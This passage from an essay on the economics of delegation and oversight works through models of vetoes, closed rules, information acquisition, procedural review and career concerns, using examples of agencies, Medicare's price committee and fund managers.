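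| Gap between the parties' aims | Strict option | What the agency does | Effect of review on the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Any | Proposes what it thinks right | None |
| From 0.5 to half the strict option | Above 2 | Proposes 0 when 1 is right | Helps |
| From 0.5 to half the strict option | Below 2, and often right | Proposes the strict option when 1 is right | Hurts |
| From 0.5 to half the strict option | Below 2, and less often right | Alternates between the strict option and 0 when 1 is right | Helps only if the strict option is seldom right |
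| Above half the strict option | Any | Always proposes 0 | Helps |

In the last row, review protects her from an agency whose aims are very different from hers, but the agency's knowledge goes unused. She ends up with the old rule, which she could have kept without consulting anyone.

The damage comes from the overseer's response to the policy she sees. Turner shows that an agency has no reason to distort its policy if the overseer reviews only its procedure and never sees the policy. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, find that a veto can also raise the quality of regulation while shifting the agency's effort towards whatever the overseer can observe. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) finds that an internal veto reduces the distortion caused by advisers' concern for their reputations, but only if the veto is confidential.

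A distorted proposal can also suit a third party. In *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies*, a legislature delegates to an agency, and an executive with different goals can overrule the agency. The agency adjusts its proposals to weaken the executive's power, which may make them better for the legislature. Review can then benefit both the legislature and the executive.

### Closed rules and the choice of fallback

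Legislatures often choose between considering a committee's bill under an open rule, which lets members amend it however they like, and a closed rule, which lets them only pass it or keep the status quo. The political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in 1987 that a legislature can benefit from a closed rule, even though it gives the committee more power, because the committee then provides better information.

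The setting is essentially the uniform quadratic case with a status quo added. The open rule corresponds to free override, under which the overseer's expected loss is 0.0308 at a bias of 0.1.

In this example of the closed rule, the bias is still 0.1 and the status quo is 0.3. If the state, *t*, is 0.1, the agent proposes his favourite decision, 0.2. His proposal reveals *t*, and the overseer accepts it because 0.2 is closer to what she wants than 0.3 is. The same happens whenever *t* is below 0.2. If *t* is above 0.6, the status quo is so far below what she wants that she again accepts the agent's favourite decision.

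When *t* is between 0.2 and 0.6, the agent does not reveal it exactly. If the overseer took a proposal of 0.55 to mean that *t* was 0.45, she would accept it, but an agent who knew that *t* was 0.35 would then propose 0.55 too. In the equilibrium that Gilligan and Krehbiel describe, the agent keeps the status quo when *t* is between 0.2 and 0.4 and always proposes 0.7 when *t* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The average value of *t* in the Upper range is 0.5, so the overseer is just willing to accept. An agent who knows that *t* is 0.45 wants 0.55 but proposes 0.7, much like the agency that asks for the strict rule when the moderate one is right.

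As long as the status quo is between *b* and 1 − 3*b*, the overseer's expected loss is *b*² + 16*b*³/3. At a bias of 0.1 this is 0.0153, half of her loss under the open rule. The closed rule does better because the agent's proposal takes effect if she accepts it, so exaggerating leaves him worse off, and over most of the range he reveals exactly what he knows. Once the bias exceeds about 0.157, the compromises in the middle of the range increase her loss so much that the open rule is better.

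The closed rule is itself a commitment by the overseer. When the agent proposes 0.2, the overseer knows that 0.1 would suit her better, so the rule holds only if she has already given up the right to amend the proposal.

Under full delegation the overseer would lose only *b*², or 0.01. This fits Dessein's finding that adding a veto to delegation usually hurts her. Hu and Lei report that Lubensky and Schmidbauer reached the same conclusion in 2018 after working out the most informative equilibrium a veto allows.

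Both results take the fallback as given. Tymofiy Mylovanov showed in 2008 that an overseer who can choose the fallback can use a veto to get the best outcome that any form of delegation allows. An example is the uniform quadratic case with the fallback at 0.9 and the bias still at 0.1. If *t* is below 0.8, the agent proposes *t* + 0.1, and the overseer accepts because 0.9 would be even further from what she wants. If *t* is higher, the agent would like more than 0.9, but she rejects any such proposal because, on average, it is too high for her. The outcome is the same as with a cap of 0.9, which is the best possible cap.

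An agent who always wants more ends up proposing only reductions. If the patient in the earlier examples could set the default, she would sign up for a nearly full course of physiotherapy and let the doctor propose a shorter one.

| Bias | Open rule | Closed rule, fallback at 0.3 | Full delegation | Closed rule, fallback at 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0032 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
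| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0153 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0827 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |

At a bias of 0.2, the veto is the best arrangement in the table if the fallback is well placed, but barely better than having no agent, where the loss is 0.0833, if it is badly placed. Few overseers can choose their fallback freely, however; a legislature, for example, inherits its status quo.

A veto can be better than full delegation, even with a fixed fallback, if the overseer would refuse the agent's worst projects. Garfagnini and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Anthony Marino in which an agent proposes the size of an investment. The threat of a veto leads the agent to avoid certain low-quality projects, so the veto can be worth keeping even when the agent's bias is small.

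### An agent who always wants the same thing

Unlike the doctor, a financial adviser on commission may want to sell the same product whatever the client needs. If the overseer gives such an agent a range of permitted decisions, he always picks his favourite, so she learns nothing from his choice. Hu and Lei show that a veto is then her best option, provided she can commit to using it at random.

In their example, a mild policy and an aggressive one are equally likely to be right. The overseer gets 1 from the right policy, −3 from the wrong one and 0 from the status quo. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the status quo, whichever policy is right. If the overseer let him decide, he would always choose the aggressive policy, and she would get −1 on average.

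Suppose instead that she commits to approving every mild proposal and half of the aggressive ones. The adviser now expects a payoff of 1 from either proposal, so he has no reason to propose the wrong one. She gets 1 when the mild policy is right and an average of 0.5 when the aggressive one is, for an overall payoff of 0.75. No other arrangement that removes his incentive to lie gives her a higher payoff.

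To keep this promise, she has to reject half of the aggressive proposals even though she knows every one of them is right. If she can't commit, she approves them all, and the adviser goes back to proposing the aggressive policy every time.

The overseer can still gain something without commitment. If the adviser proposes the aggressive policy whenever it is right and also a third of the time when it isn't, an aggressive proposal is right three times in four. She is then indifferent between approving and rejecting it, so she is willing to approve half of these proposals. That approval rate makes him indifferent about what to propose. Her payoff in this equilibrium is 1/3, so being able to commit adds more to her payoff here than everything she can learn without it.

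Hu and Lei extend the result to a continuous range of facts and decisions. In the best arrangement, the overseer again vetoes at random, but only when the agent's proposal is extreme enough, and more often the more extreme it is. Real overseers who announce such odds and keep to them are hard to find. An overseer who has time to examine only some large requests may come close to this arrangement by accident.

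### Medicare's price committee

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for the elderly, is a real-world example of an overseer that nearly always accepts. It pays physicians roughly 70 billion dollars a year and bases the price of each service partly on how much work it involves, which practising doctors know far better than officials do. Medicare therefore relies on a committee convened by the American Medical Association and made up mostly of representatives of medical specialties. For each service under review, the specialties that perform it survey their members and propose a value. The committee evaluates the proposal and makes a recommendation, and Medicare adopts more than 90 per cent of these recommendations.

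Chan and Dickstein (2018), in *Industry Input in Policymaking*, used data on every proposal the committee discussed from 1992 to 2013 to test whether it favours specialties whose interests resemble those of its members. They measured this resemblance, which they call affiliation, from the services each specialty performs. Two specialties that bill for many of the same services tend to gain and lose from the same price changes.

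Simply comparing prices would be misleading, because the specialties closest to the committee might also do the most demanding work. Chan and Dickstein therefore controlled for the meeting at which the committee considered a proposal and for each specialty's share of the Medicare patients who receive the service. Most of the remaining variation in closeness to the committee came from which eligible specialties happened to take part in a proposal. This variation was unrelated to other features of a service that predict its price, which supports treating it as close to random.

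Raising affiliation by one standard deviation raised the price by 10 per cent. If every proposal had the same affiliation and Medicare's budget stayed fixed, about 1.9 per cent of revenue, or 1.3 billion dollars of Medicare spending a year, would move between specialties. Emergency medicine would gain 17 per cent, and infectious disease specialists would lose 5.8 per cent.

Affiliation also changed the information in the proposals. Specialties close to the committee surveyed fewer physicians and got fewer responses, so they supplied less evidence that anyone could check. Yet private insurers, who set their own prices, followed Medicare's price changes more closely when the changes came from proposals by specialties closer to the committee. Chan and Dickstein take this as a sign that a friendly committee may learn more overall, because specialties tell it things that no survey could verify,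 such as how difficult a procedure is. The same reasoning explains why an intermediary with half the agent's bias was worth using in the standard model. But Chan and Dickstein's inference assumes that insurers follow Medicare's prices because they are accurate, and insurers could have other reasons.

The 10 per cent effect is good evidence that an overseer can see every recommendation and still not remove the bias. Medicare could in principle have learned which specialties the committee favours and marked down their prices. But it adopted more than 90 per cent of the committee's recommendations, so it can't have done much of that.

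The study provides much less evidence about whether review helps. It compares proposals with more and less affiliation, but Medicare had the final say over all of them, so there is no comparison group of prices that it couldn't refuse. Medicare can also do more than accept or reject, since the committee only advises it. The high adoption rate is equally consistent with an overseer who defers because she can't improve on expert advice and with a committee that shades its recommendations to get them through. In Turner's example, the overseer upheld every rule and would have been better off with no power to strike any down. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what the committee would have recommended if Medicare had been bound to accept it.

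## When the agent must first pay to become informed

So far the agent has known the facts from the start. In practice, a doctor has to examine the knee, and an agency has to do research before it knows how strict a rule should be. If the agent has to do the work of finding out and the overseer can take over the decision afterwards, the agent may not bother.

Economists call this a hold-up problem. One party makes an investment that is valuable only within a particular relationship, and the other party's later choices determine how much the first party gets back. Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007) applies the idea to government officials. An official's mastery of an agency's records system and the details of its policies is worth much less in any other job. If the legislature then dismisses him, or uses his expertise for policies he dislikes, he may not benefit enough to justify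 the effort of learning. An official who foresees this may never acquire the expertise.

### What knowledge is worth to the agent

This example returns to the uniform quadratic case with a bias of 0.1, but now neither party knows *t* at first. The agent can pay to learn it exactly. The overseer can see whether the agent has investigated, but not what he found.

An agent with full authority who doesn't investigate picks 0.6, the best guess by his own standard, and has an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. If he investigates, he picks *t* + 0.1 and loses nothing. He will therefore pay up to 0.0833 to learn *t*.

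When the overseer can override the agent, she picks 0.5 if he hasn't investigated, and he loses 0.0833 + 0.1² = 0.0933. If he has investigated, he can credibly tell her only whether *t* is above or below 0.3, and he loses 0.0408, as before. Investigating is therefore worth only the difference to him, 0.0525.

When investigating costs 0.07, the agent does it only if the overseer has promised to leave his decision alone. Her loss is then 0.01. If she keeps the right to override him, he learns nothing and her loss is 0.0833, more than eight times as large. Keeping that right tripled her loss when the agent was already informed.

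In this example, the agent's incentive to investigate would be just as strong if the overseer used everything he learned for her own benefit. Suppose she could work out *t* exactly from his decision and always chose *t*. He would lose 0.01 if he investigated and 0.0933 if he didn't. Investigating would therefore reduce his loss by 0.0833, the same as under full authority, because her control adds 0.01 to his loss either way.

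The possibility of override weakens the agent's incentive to investigate because it makes him guarded in what he communicates. He would learn an exact number but convey only a rough version of it. As his bias grows, he can convey less, so investigating is worth less to him. It is worth 0.0225 at a bias of 0.2 and nothing at 0.25 or more. A cap on his decisions weakens the incentive much less. With a bias of 0.1 and the best cap, 0.9, investigating is still worth 0.0807 to him.

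His incentive is weaker still if the overseer can't see whether he investigated. He could then skip the work and report that *t* is above 0.3. She would choose 0.65, close to the 0.6 he would have picked himself, and his loss would be 0.0858. Investigating would therefore reduce his loss by only 0.0450. If the effort of investigating is equivalent to a loss of 0.05, the overseer can count on him to investigate only if she can check that he did.

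### Formal and real authority

An overseer who knows too much can also discourage an agent from becoming informed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An overseer with formal authority but little knowledge will approve whatever a reasonably well-aligned agent proposes, for fear of picking something worse, so the agent has real authority. The overseer takes it back only when she has learned enough on her own to choose.

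In their model, the two parties face several projects that look alike, and at least one would be disastrous for each party. Each party can put in effort for a chance of learning what all the projects are worth. Suppose the overseer's favourite is worth 100 to her and 20 to the agent, and his favourite is worth 100 to him and 80 to her. Suppose also that the effort needed for a chance *e* of becoming informed takes 50*e*² off his payoff, so each extra percentage point takes off more than the last.

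If the overseer never learns anything, the agent gets his favourite project whenever he is informed, so his best choice is to make sure he is informed. If she is informed 40 per cent of the time, she overrules him that often, and his effort is then wasted. Being informed is now worth 60 to him instead of 100, and his best choice is a 60 per cent chance of being informed. The table compares her payoff from keeping formal authority, before subtracting any cost of her own research, with her payoff from giving it to him. If she gives it to him, she can still suggest a project when he has found nothing.

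| Chance she is informed | Chance he is, if she can overrule | Her payoff | Chance he is, if he has authority | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80.0 | 100% | 80.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 71.2 | 96% | 77.6 |
| 40% | 60% | 68.8 | 92% | 76.8 |
| 60% | 40% | 72.8 | 88% | 77.6 |
| 80% | 20% | 83.2 | 84% | 80.0 |

An overseer who can overrule does no better than one who knows nothing until she is informed three quarters of the time. Below about 73 per cent, she does better by giving up the right to overrule. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that firms keep control of the activities they know best from experience. Delegation would help less if the agent liked her favourite project more, because he would leave more of the searching to her. If that project were worth 80 to him instead of 20, she would do slightly better in the 40 per cent row by keeping control.

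The overseer usually chooses how much to find out herself, and this can further discourage the agent from becoming informed. The less he investigates, the more reason she has to investigate, which gives him even less reason to do so. If their aims are far apart, he may also withhold information that would make her research easier.

Aghion and Tirole contrast this with situations where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzling or cheating on taxes. In those situations, more checking makes the agent behave better, but it discourages him when his job is to discover something neither side knows yet.

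An overseer who wants to encourage the agent therefore needs to convince him that she won't interfere too often. One way is to let him start a project without approval, so that stopping it later is expensive. She will then overrule him only when a lot is at stake. He works harder than if he needed her approval first, though not as hard as under full delegation.

An overseer can also commit to intervening less by being too busy. In the model, subordinates' effort depends on how much attention their manager pays them, so she does best with more subordinates than would otherwise be justified. Telling them that she plans to play golf all afternoon wouldn't have the same effect, because she could change her mind. An overseer who deals with many agents can also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters.

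Aghion and Tirole support these predictions mostly with casual observation of companies, and point out that real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often managers overrule their subordinates would miss the projects that subordinates never propose because they expect to be overruled.

Gailmard and Patty reach a related conclusion about civil servants, that a legislature can have expertise only by accepting officials with agendas of their own. The legislature in their model can't pay officials for learning, but it benefits from giving experts more discretion. That discretion appeals only to officials who care about policy, whom Gailmard and Patty call "zealots". Job security matters too, because an official who expects to leave soon has little time to enjoy the discretion. The "slackers", who don't care about policy, would make ideal experts because they would carry out whatever the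 legislature wanted, but they have no reason to become experts.

### When the overseer can see only part of the work

An overseer who has only a veto can't use the agent's research to write her own policy, but she can refuse a proposal that looks badly prepared, and this may lead the agent to prepare it better.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson study an agency that writes a rule and a court that can only uphold it or strike it down. The agency can improve the rule through work the court can see, such as compiling a detailed record, and through work it can't see, such as informal analysis. Both sides want a better rule, but the agency has to do the work, and the two may disagree about how good a rule must be to replace the status quo.

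Suppose *v* units of visible work and *h* units of hidden work produce a rule of quality 4√*v* + 4√*h* and cost the agency (*v* + *h*)²/2. Left alone, the agency does one unit of each. The rule then has a quality of 8 and the work costs 2, so the agency's payoff is 6.

Now suppose the court values the status quo at 9. It can't observe the rule's quality directly, but it can infer from the agency's visible work how much hidden work the agency did. To get its rule upheld, the agency raises visible work to 2.45 units. Each further unit of work is then more burdensome, so the agency cuts hidden work to 0.47. The rule's quality is 9, and the agency's payoff falls to 4.74. If the agency had split the same total effort evenly between visible and hidden work, the rule's quality would have been 9.66.

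Review therefore produces a better rule but wastes some of the agency's effort. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson suggest this is why judicial review may encourage agencies to compile lawyerly records instead of doing more useful work. They expect a similar distortion from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major US regulations, because it is better at checking costs and benefits that are easy to quantify.

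Sometimes the waste prevents a rule that both sides would want. If the agency values the status quo at 5, it gives up, because meeting the court's standard would leave it with a payoff of only 4.74. If the court could see all the work, 1.27 units of each kind would be enough, and the agency's payoff would be 5.80. The agency could then do a little more than the court required, and both would be better off than under the status quo.

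The agency therefore has no reason to hide its work from the court. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that reforms should make it easier for agencies to show what they did, or make overseers better at understanding it, instead of forcing agencies to disclose. This result assumes the court can't commit to a tougher standard. The court might like to threaten to strike down any rule of quality below 9.5, for example, but it would uphold a rule of quality 9.2 if it saw one. If the court could keep such threats, the agency might have more reason to hide its work.

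Whether society gains from review depends on what else the agency could do with its effort and whose aims society shares. If the agency would otherwise waste its time and society values the status quo as the agency does, the best court is more hostile to new rules than society is, because it makes the agency work harder, but not so hostile that the agency gives up. If the effort has better uses and society values the status quo as the court does, review helps only if it stops the agency from regulating at all. In the example, society would get 9 from the status quo, 6 from a rule without review and 4.74 from a rule with it.

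### Reviewing procedure or substance

The court in that model sees some of the agency's work but doesn't judge its choice of policy. Turner compares an overseer who reviews only how carefully an agency worked with one who also sees the rule it chose. Letting the overseer see the rule can distort an informed agency's choices, as in the earlier pollution rule example and in Patty and Turner's model. Letting the overseer see it can also make the agency less careful.

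Suppose again that the overseer wants 0.6 less tightening than the agency. The agency's preferred amount is 0 in 20 per cent of cases, 1 in 60 per cent and 1.5 in 20 per cent. If the agency works carelessly, the outcome misses its target by a random amount, with an average squared miss of 0.1. Careful work removes the miss but takes effort that lowers the agency's payoff by 0.5. If the overseer strikes a rule down, the old rule stays in force, with the same average squared miss.

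With no review, taking care reduces the agency's loss by only 0.1, so the agency is careless. It chooses the rule it thinks is right, and the overseer's expected loss is 0.6² + 0.1 = 0.46.

Now suppose the overseer can check how carefully the agency worked but can't see the rule. Her expected loss is 0.36 if she upholds a carefully made rule, 0.46 if she upholds a carelessly made one and 0.43 if she strikes a rule down, so she upholds only careful work. Losing its rule would leave the agency worse off by at least 1.15 on average, while being careful leaves it worse off by only 0.5, so it works carefully. It also has no reason to distort a rule she won't see, so her expected loss falls to 0.36.

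If she sees the rule as well, she can tell when the agency has chosen the moderate amount, 1. Upholding a careful rule of 1 would give her a loss of 0.36, while striking it down would give her a loss of 0.4² + 0.1 = 0.26, so she strikes it down however carefully the agency prepared it. When 1 is right, the agency therefore proposes either 1.5 or nothing. Care no longer protects the rule the agency most often wants and is worth only slightly more than 0.1 to the agency, so it goes back to being careless. Her loss is 0.43, which is lower than with no review but higher than if she had looked only at procedure.

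Seeing the rule doesn't always hurt her. If the strict option is more than 2, the agency responds to review by proposing nothing when 1 is right, which she prefers anyway. In the range of disagreement that Turner compares, procedural review is then better for her only if care is worth more to her than blocking the moderate rules. Care must also be burdensome enough that the agency would skip it under wider review, but not so burdensome that the agency would skip it under procedural review. When the two sides' aims are closer, wider review can encourage care, because she will accept a careful moderate rule but not a careless one.

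Procedural review also works only if the overseer cannot see the rule itself. If she could, she would want to strike down moderate rules, and the agency would expect this. Turner therefore treats procedural review as a matter of institutional design, in which the overseer may gain from a less transparent process. A court that the law confines to procedural questions has this advantage over a legislature that can read the rule whenever it likes.

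### When keeping authority makes the agent work harder

In the example with a bias of 0.1, the agent could only investigate fully or not at all. More often, an agent can choose how much research to do. He stops when more research would no longer be worth it to him, even if the overseer would benefit from it. She can sometimes use her control of the decision to get him to do more.

Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, study an agent who can run any number of trials, each of which succeeds with probability *t*. After *n* trials, the expected squared error of the best estimate of *t* is 1/(6(*n* + 2)). Suppose each trial costs 0.01 and the agent's bias is 0.05. If he has full authority, he runs two trials, because a third would reduce the error by only 0.0083. The overseer's loss is then 0.0442, of which 0.0417 comes from the remaining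 uncertainty and 0.0025 from the agent's bias.

Suppose instead that she keeps the decision and ignores his advice unless he has run six trials. If he runs six, his loss from uncertainty is 0.0208 and the trials cost 0.06, for a total of 0.0808. If he runs none, she ignores him, and his loss from uncertainty is 0.0833. Her control adds 0.0025 to his loss in both cases, so his loss is still smaller with six trials, and he runs them. At this bias he reports the results honestly, because her possible estimates are an eighth apart, more than twice his bias. Her loss is 0.0208, less than half of what it is under delegation. If she ran the trials herself at the same cost, she too would stop at two, and her expected error would be twice as large.

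The threat is credible because babbling is always an equilibrium, so the two can revert to it if he runs fewer trials. Argenziano and colleagues compare this with US courts, where a judge may exclude an expert witness whose testimony doesn't rest on sufficient facts. The overseer can sometimes get extra research even if she can't see how much he has done, but only under stronger conditions. In either case the bias must be small, or he won't pass on what he learns.

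Differences of opinion can have a similar effect. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who wants the same thing as the overseer but starts with a different view of the facts. Suppose the overseer expects *t* to be 0.5 and the adviser expects it to be 0.6. Without evidence, the overseer chooses 0.5, which the adviser thinks is too low. He expects evidence to bring her closer to his view, which gives him a reason to look for it. If he made the decision himself, he could choose 0.6 without evidence, so he would have less reason to look for any.

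He expects her control to add 0.1² = 0.01 to his loss if he finds nothing. In the opening example, her control added the same amount whether or not he investigated, because they still disagreed once they knew *t*. Here they would agree, so he can avoid the loss by finding evidence. But he may hide evidence that supports her view. As *Opinions as Incentives* argues, this matters little if the disagreement is small, so she does best with an adviser who disagrees with her at least slightly. She must also make the decision herself, because delegating it would remove his need to persuade her.

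Who controls the decision can also affect what the agent chooses to study. In Deimen and Szalay (2019), *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with full authority learns only which action is best for himself. If he has to advise an overseer who discounts self-serving information, he may instead study questions that are equally useful to both of them. She is then better off keeping the decision than delegating it.

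### Choosing an agent who disagrees

Even an overseer who delegates may prefer an agent who disagrees with her a little. In Ball and Gao's *Benefiting from Bias* (2023), the overseer first commits to a list of permitted decisions, and the agent then works for a chance to learn the state. She can make him work harder by banning the decision he would make if he learned nothing.

With a bias of 0.1, that decision is 0.6. If the overseer bans everything between 0.5 and 0.7, an agent who has learned nothing is indifferent between those two endpoints. If he takes 0.5, his loss rises from 0.0833 to 0.0933. An agent who knows *t* rarely needs the banned decisions, so his average loss is only 0.0007. The ban therefore raises the value of success from 0.0833 to 0.0927. The overseer loses almost nothing, since she would choose 0.5 if she knew nothing.

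An unbiased agent who learned nothing would also choose 0.5. To punish him equally, the overseer would have to ban every decision between 0.4 and 0.6, and whenever his research failed, he would pick a decision that was worse for both of them. Ball and Gao show that, for a range of research costs, she therefore does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. In their main example, the bias she prefers is never more than about 0.045, whereas delegating to an agent who is already informed is worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5.

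Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) find in *Optimally Biased Expertise* that disagreement can help even without a ban. Suppose one of two policies is worth 1 to both parties and the other is worth nothing. An agent who is 70 per cent sure which is better gains 0.3 on average by finding out, and one who is 60 per cent sure gains 0.4. If research costs 0.35, only the less certain agent does it.

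If agents can choose what kind of evidence to look for, the most uncertain agent available may not be the best one to hire. Agents concentrate on avoiding the mistakes they think most likely, so one whose beliefs are very different from the overseer's guards against the wrong mistakes. In Ilinov and colleagues' model, an overseer who is 70 per cent sure of a policy does best with an agent who is about 60 per cent sure of the same policy. The best choice is the same whether the agent makes the decision or only recommends one. The overseer needs to know what each candidate believes before he starts, which is plausible mainly for experts who have already taken a public position.

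## When the agent wants to look competent

In the pollution example, an agency asked for a stricter rule than it believed in so that its proposal would survive a veto. An agent can also go against what he knows when nobody can block him and he doesn't care which decision is made. He can do so just because he wants the overseer to think he is competent, since she decides whether to keep, promote or replace him.

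Economists call an agent's desire to look competent "career concerns." Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that the effect of this motive depends on what the overseer can see. Able agents make good decisions, so an agent who wants to seem able has a reason to get the decision right if the overseer sees how it turned out. But if she sees the decision itself, he may do what an able agent would most likely have done, even when his own information points the other way.

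### An official who ignores his own analysis

Suppose an official must choose between two health reforms, A and B. Only one will work, and everyone knows beforehand that there is a 60 per cent chance it is A. An able official's analysis always points to the right reform, while a weak official's does so 65 per cent of the time. Half of all officials are able, and this official doesn't know whether he is one of them. The overseer sees his choice at once, but she has to judge him before the reform shows results, which takes years.

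If every official followed his analysis, able officials would choose A 60 per cent of the time. Weak officials would choose it 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53 per cent of the time, because their mistakes push their choices closer to an even split. The probability that an official is able would then be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.53) = 0.53 if he chose A and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.47) = 0.46 if he chose B.

An official whose analysis points to B can be 76 per cent sure that B is right and still do better by choosing A. He also can't follow his analysis only some of the time. He would do that only if both reforms made the same impression, and one of them looks better as long as his choice depends on his analysis at all. So every official chooses A, and the overseer learns nothing from the choice.

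This hurts the overseer in two ways. The official picks the right reform 60 per cent of the time instead of 82.5, and she learns nothing about whether he is able, which she needs to know to decide whether to keep him. Her right to override him doesn't help, because there is no bias to correct for and A is what she would choose herself if she knew only the original odds.

### What seeing the outcome restores

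Now suppose the overseer waits until she knows whether the reform worked. An able official is never wrong, so failure proves that he is weak. After a success, the chance that he is able rises to 1/(1 + 0.65) = 0.61. If his analysis points to B, he expects a reputation of 0.76 × 0.61 = 0.46 from choosing B and only 0.24 × 0.61 = 0.15 from choosing A, so he follows his analysis.

In this example, a 19 per cent chance that the overseer will learn the result before judging the agent is enough to keep him honest. Prat proves more generally that the more likely the overseer is to see outcomes, the more often she can see decisions without causing conformity. He therefore expects governments to keep decisions secret until their effects begin to show. By his account, all thirty-odd countries with open-government codes allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress, and Swedes had no right to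 information about a decision until the government had implemented it. This fits the theory, though governments have other reasons for secrecy.

Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, found that seeing outcomes can leave an overseer worse off when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose that adopting B when A is right does ten times as much damage as adopting A when B is right. The overseer then wants A even from an official who is 76 per cent sure of B. He chooses A to protect his reputation if she can't see outcomes. But if she can see them, either mistake reveals him as weak, so he tries equally hard to avoid both and sometimes picks B. If a mistaken A counts as a loss of 1, seeing outcomes raises her expected loss from 0.4 to 1.12. Fox and Van Weelden also show that if one option is likely enough beforehand to be the right one, the overseer never does best by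 seeing both the decision and the outcome.

An agent may also prevent the outcome. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, study an expert whose certificate a client needs before starting a project. Success requires a sound project and effort from the client. When the client works harder, a failure is harder to blame on poor execution, so it damages the expert's reputation more. Making effort easier for the client can therefore lead an expert who worries about future income to withhold his certificate for good. The client loses the project, and nobody finds out how able the expert is. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

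### When seeing the decision hurts anyway

In the reform example, the overseer could safely see the official's choice as long as she also saw the result. Prat's main finding concerns cases where the overseer always sees the result and still does better if she doesn't see the choice.

For example, a fund manager might have to either buy a company's shares or bet against them. There is a 50% chance that a takeover is coming, in which case he should buy. Otherwise, he should bet against the shares. An able manager always recognises a coming takeover, but when none is coming, his analysis is wrong half the time. A weak manager's analysis is wrong half the time in both cases. Half of all managers are able and the rest are weak, and no manager knows which kind he is.

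Suppose managers follow their analysis and the investor sees both the trade and what happened to the company. A manager who bought is able with probability 2/3 if the takeover came and 1/2 if it didn't. For a manager who bet against the company, those probabilities are 0 and 1/2. Buying makes a manager look better if the takeover comes and no worse if it doesn't, so every manager buys. Managers are then right half the time, and the investor learns nothing about their ability.

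If the investor sees only whether the fund made money, the manager can't impress her by buying as such. He can impress her only by being right, so he follows his analysis and is right 5/8 of the time. She also learns something about him, because success raises the chance that he is able to 3/5 and failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat gives 2/5 for failure, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

The trouble comes from how unevenly ability matters. An able manager is much better than a weak one at recognising takeovers and no better at recognising their absence. Buying therefore improves a manager's reputation if the takeover comes and leaves it unchanged if it doesn't, while betting against the company can only damage it. Prat's condition makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability of a takeover. Let *c*₁ be how often managers on average read the situation correctly when a takeover is coming,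 and *g*₁ how much more often able managers do so than weak ones. Let *c*₀ and *g*₀ be the same quantities when no takeover is coming. If the overseer always sees outcomes, she can see decisions without harm if and only if

*p*(1 − *c*₀) / ((1 − *p*)*c*₁) ≤ *g*₀/*g*₁ ≤ *pc*₀ / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *c*₁)).

For the fund manager, the limits are 2/3 and 2, and *g*₀/*g*₁ is 0, so the condition fails. It would hold if able managers were right at least three quarters of the time when no takeover was coming. In the reform example, ability matters equally in both states, so the ratio is 1. The limits are about 0.32 and 7.1, so the condition holds.

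When the condition holds, seeing the decision doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and the overseer learns at least as much about his ability as she would without seeing it. When the condition fails, seeing the decision makes his decisions worse and teaches her less about him. Earlier work on career concerns had found a trade-off between the agent's behaviour and what the overseer learns. In Bengt Holmström's model, for example, an agent works less hard to prove himself if the overseer already knows more about him, but she knows better whom to keep.

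The overseer again needs to commit in advance, this time to not looking. Once a manager has followed his analysis, the investor would learn more from his trades than from his returns, so she will want to see them. The more lopsided the effect of ability, the more she would learn by looking, and the more likely managers would have been to ignore their analysis if they had expected her to look. As Prat puts it, she opposes disclosure beforehand exactly when she would benefit most from it afterwards.

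His evidence from real funds is suggestive at best. He cites a 1992 comparison in which American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds did, although professional investors watch pension funds closely. Pension investors typically hear managers explain their strategy, while mutual fund investors look mainly at yearly returns. The researchers offered close monitoring as only one of several possible explanations for the pension funds' lower returns.

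The official and the fund manager both got their analysis without effort. If an agent has to work to become informed, letting the overseer see his choice can make him work either more or less, according to *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise* (Bar-Isaac, 2012). An agent whose choice is seen leans towards projects that look good, and how hard he works to become informed depends partly on how much his knowledge affects whether those projects succeed.

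### Committees that stick to their guns

Prat's agents don't know how able they are. An agent who does know can also look competent by never changing his mind. Fehrler and Hughes (2016) modeled this in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* and tested the model on 132 students in Zurich.

In each round, two students formed a committee that had to decide whether a jar was blue or red, when it was equally likely to be either. Blue was the status quo, and the committee chose red only if both members voted for it. A quarter of members were able and received a ball that always matched the jar. The others received a ball that matched it 55 per cent of the time. Each member knew his own ability. Members first told each other the colour of their ball, then chatted freely for 90 seconds, and then voted.

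A third student acted as overseer. She always learned the true colour and then estimated the chance that each member was able. She earned more when her estimates were closer to the truth, and the members earned more when her estimates were higher. In some sessions she saw only the committee's decision, in others she also saw the individual votes, and in the rest she saw everything, including the chat.

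If she sees only the decision, the members share a single reputation, so they have an incentive to pool what they know. A weak member admits that he is weak and follows an able partner. If she sees everything, theory predicts that no weak member will admit he is weak. He also won't change his vote after hearing that his partner's ball was a different colour, because an able member never would, and switching would reveal that he is weak. Each member votes for the colour of his own ball, and the committee rarely agrees on red. If she sees the votes but not the chat, the members can still pool their information in private, and theory predicts the same errors as when she sees only the decision.

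The table shows how often committees chose the wrong colour, with the predicted figures for comparison.

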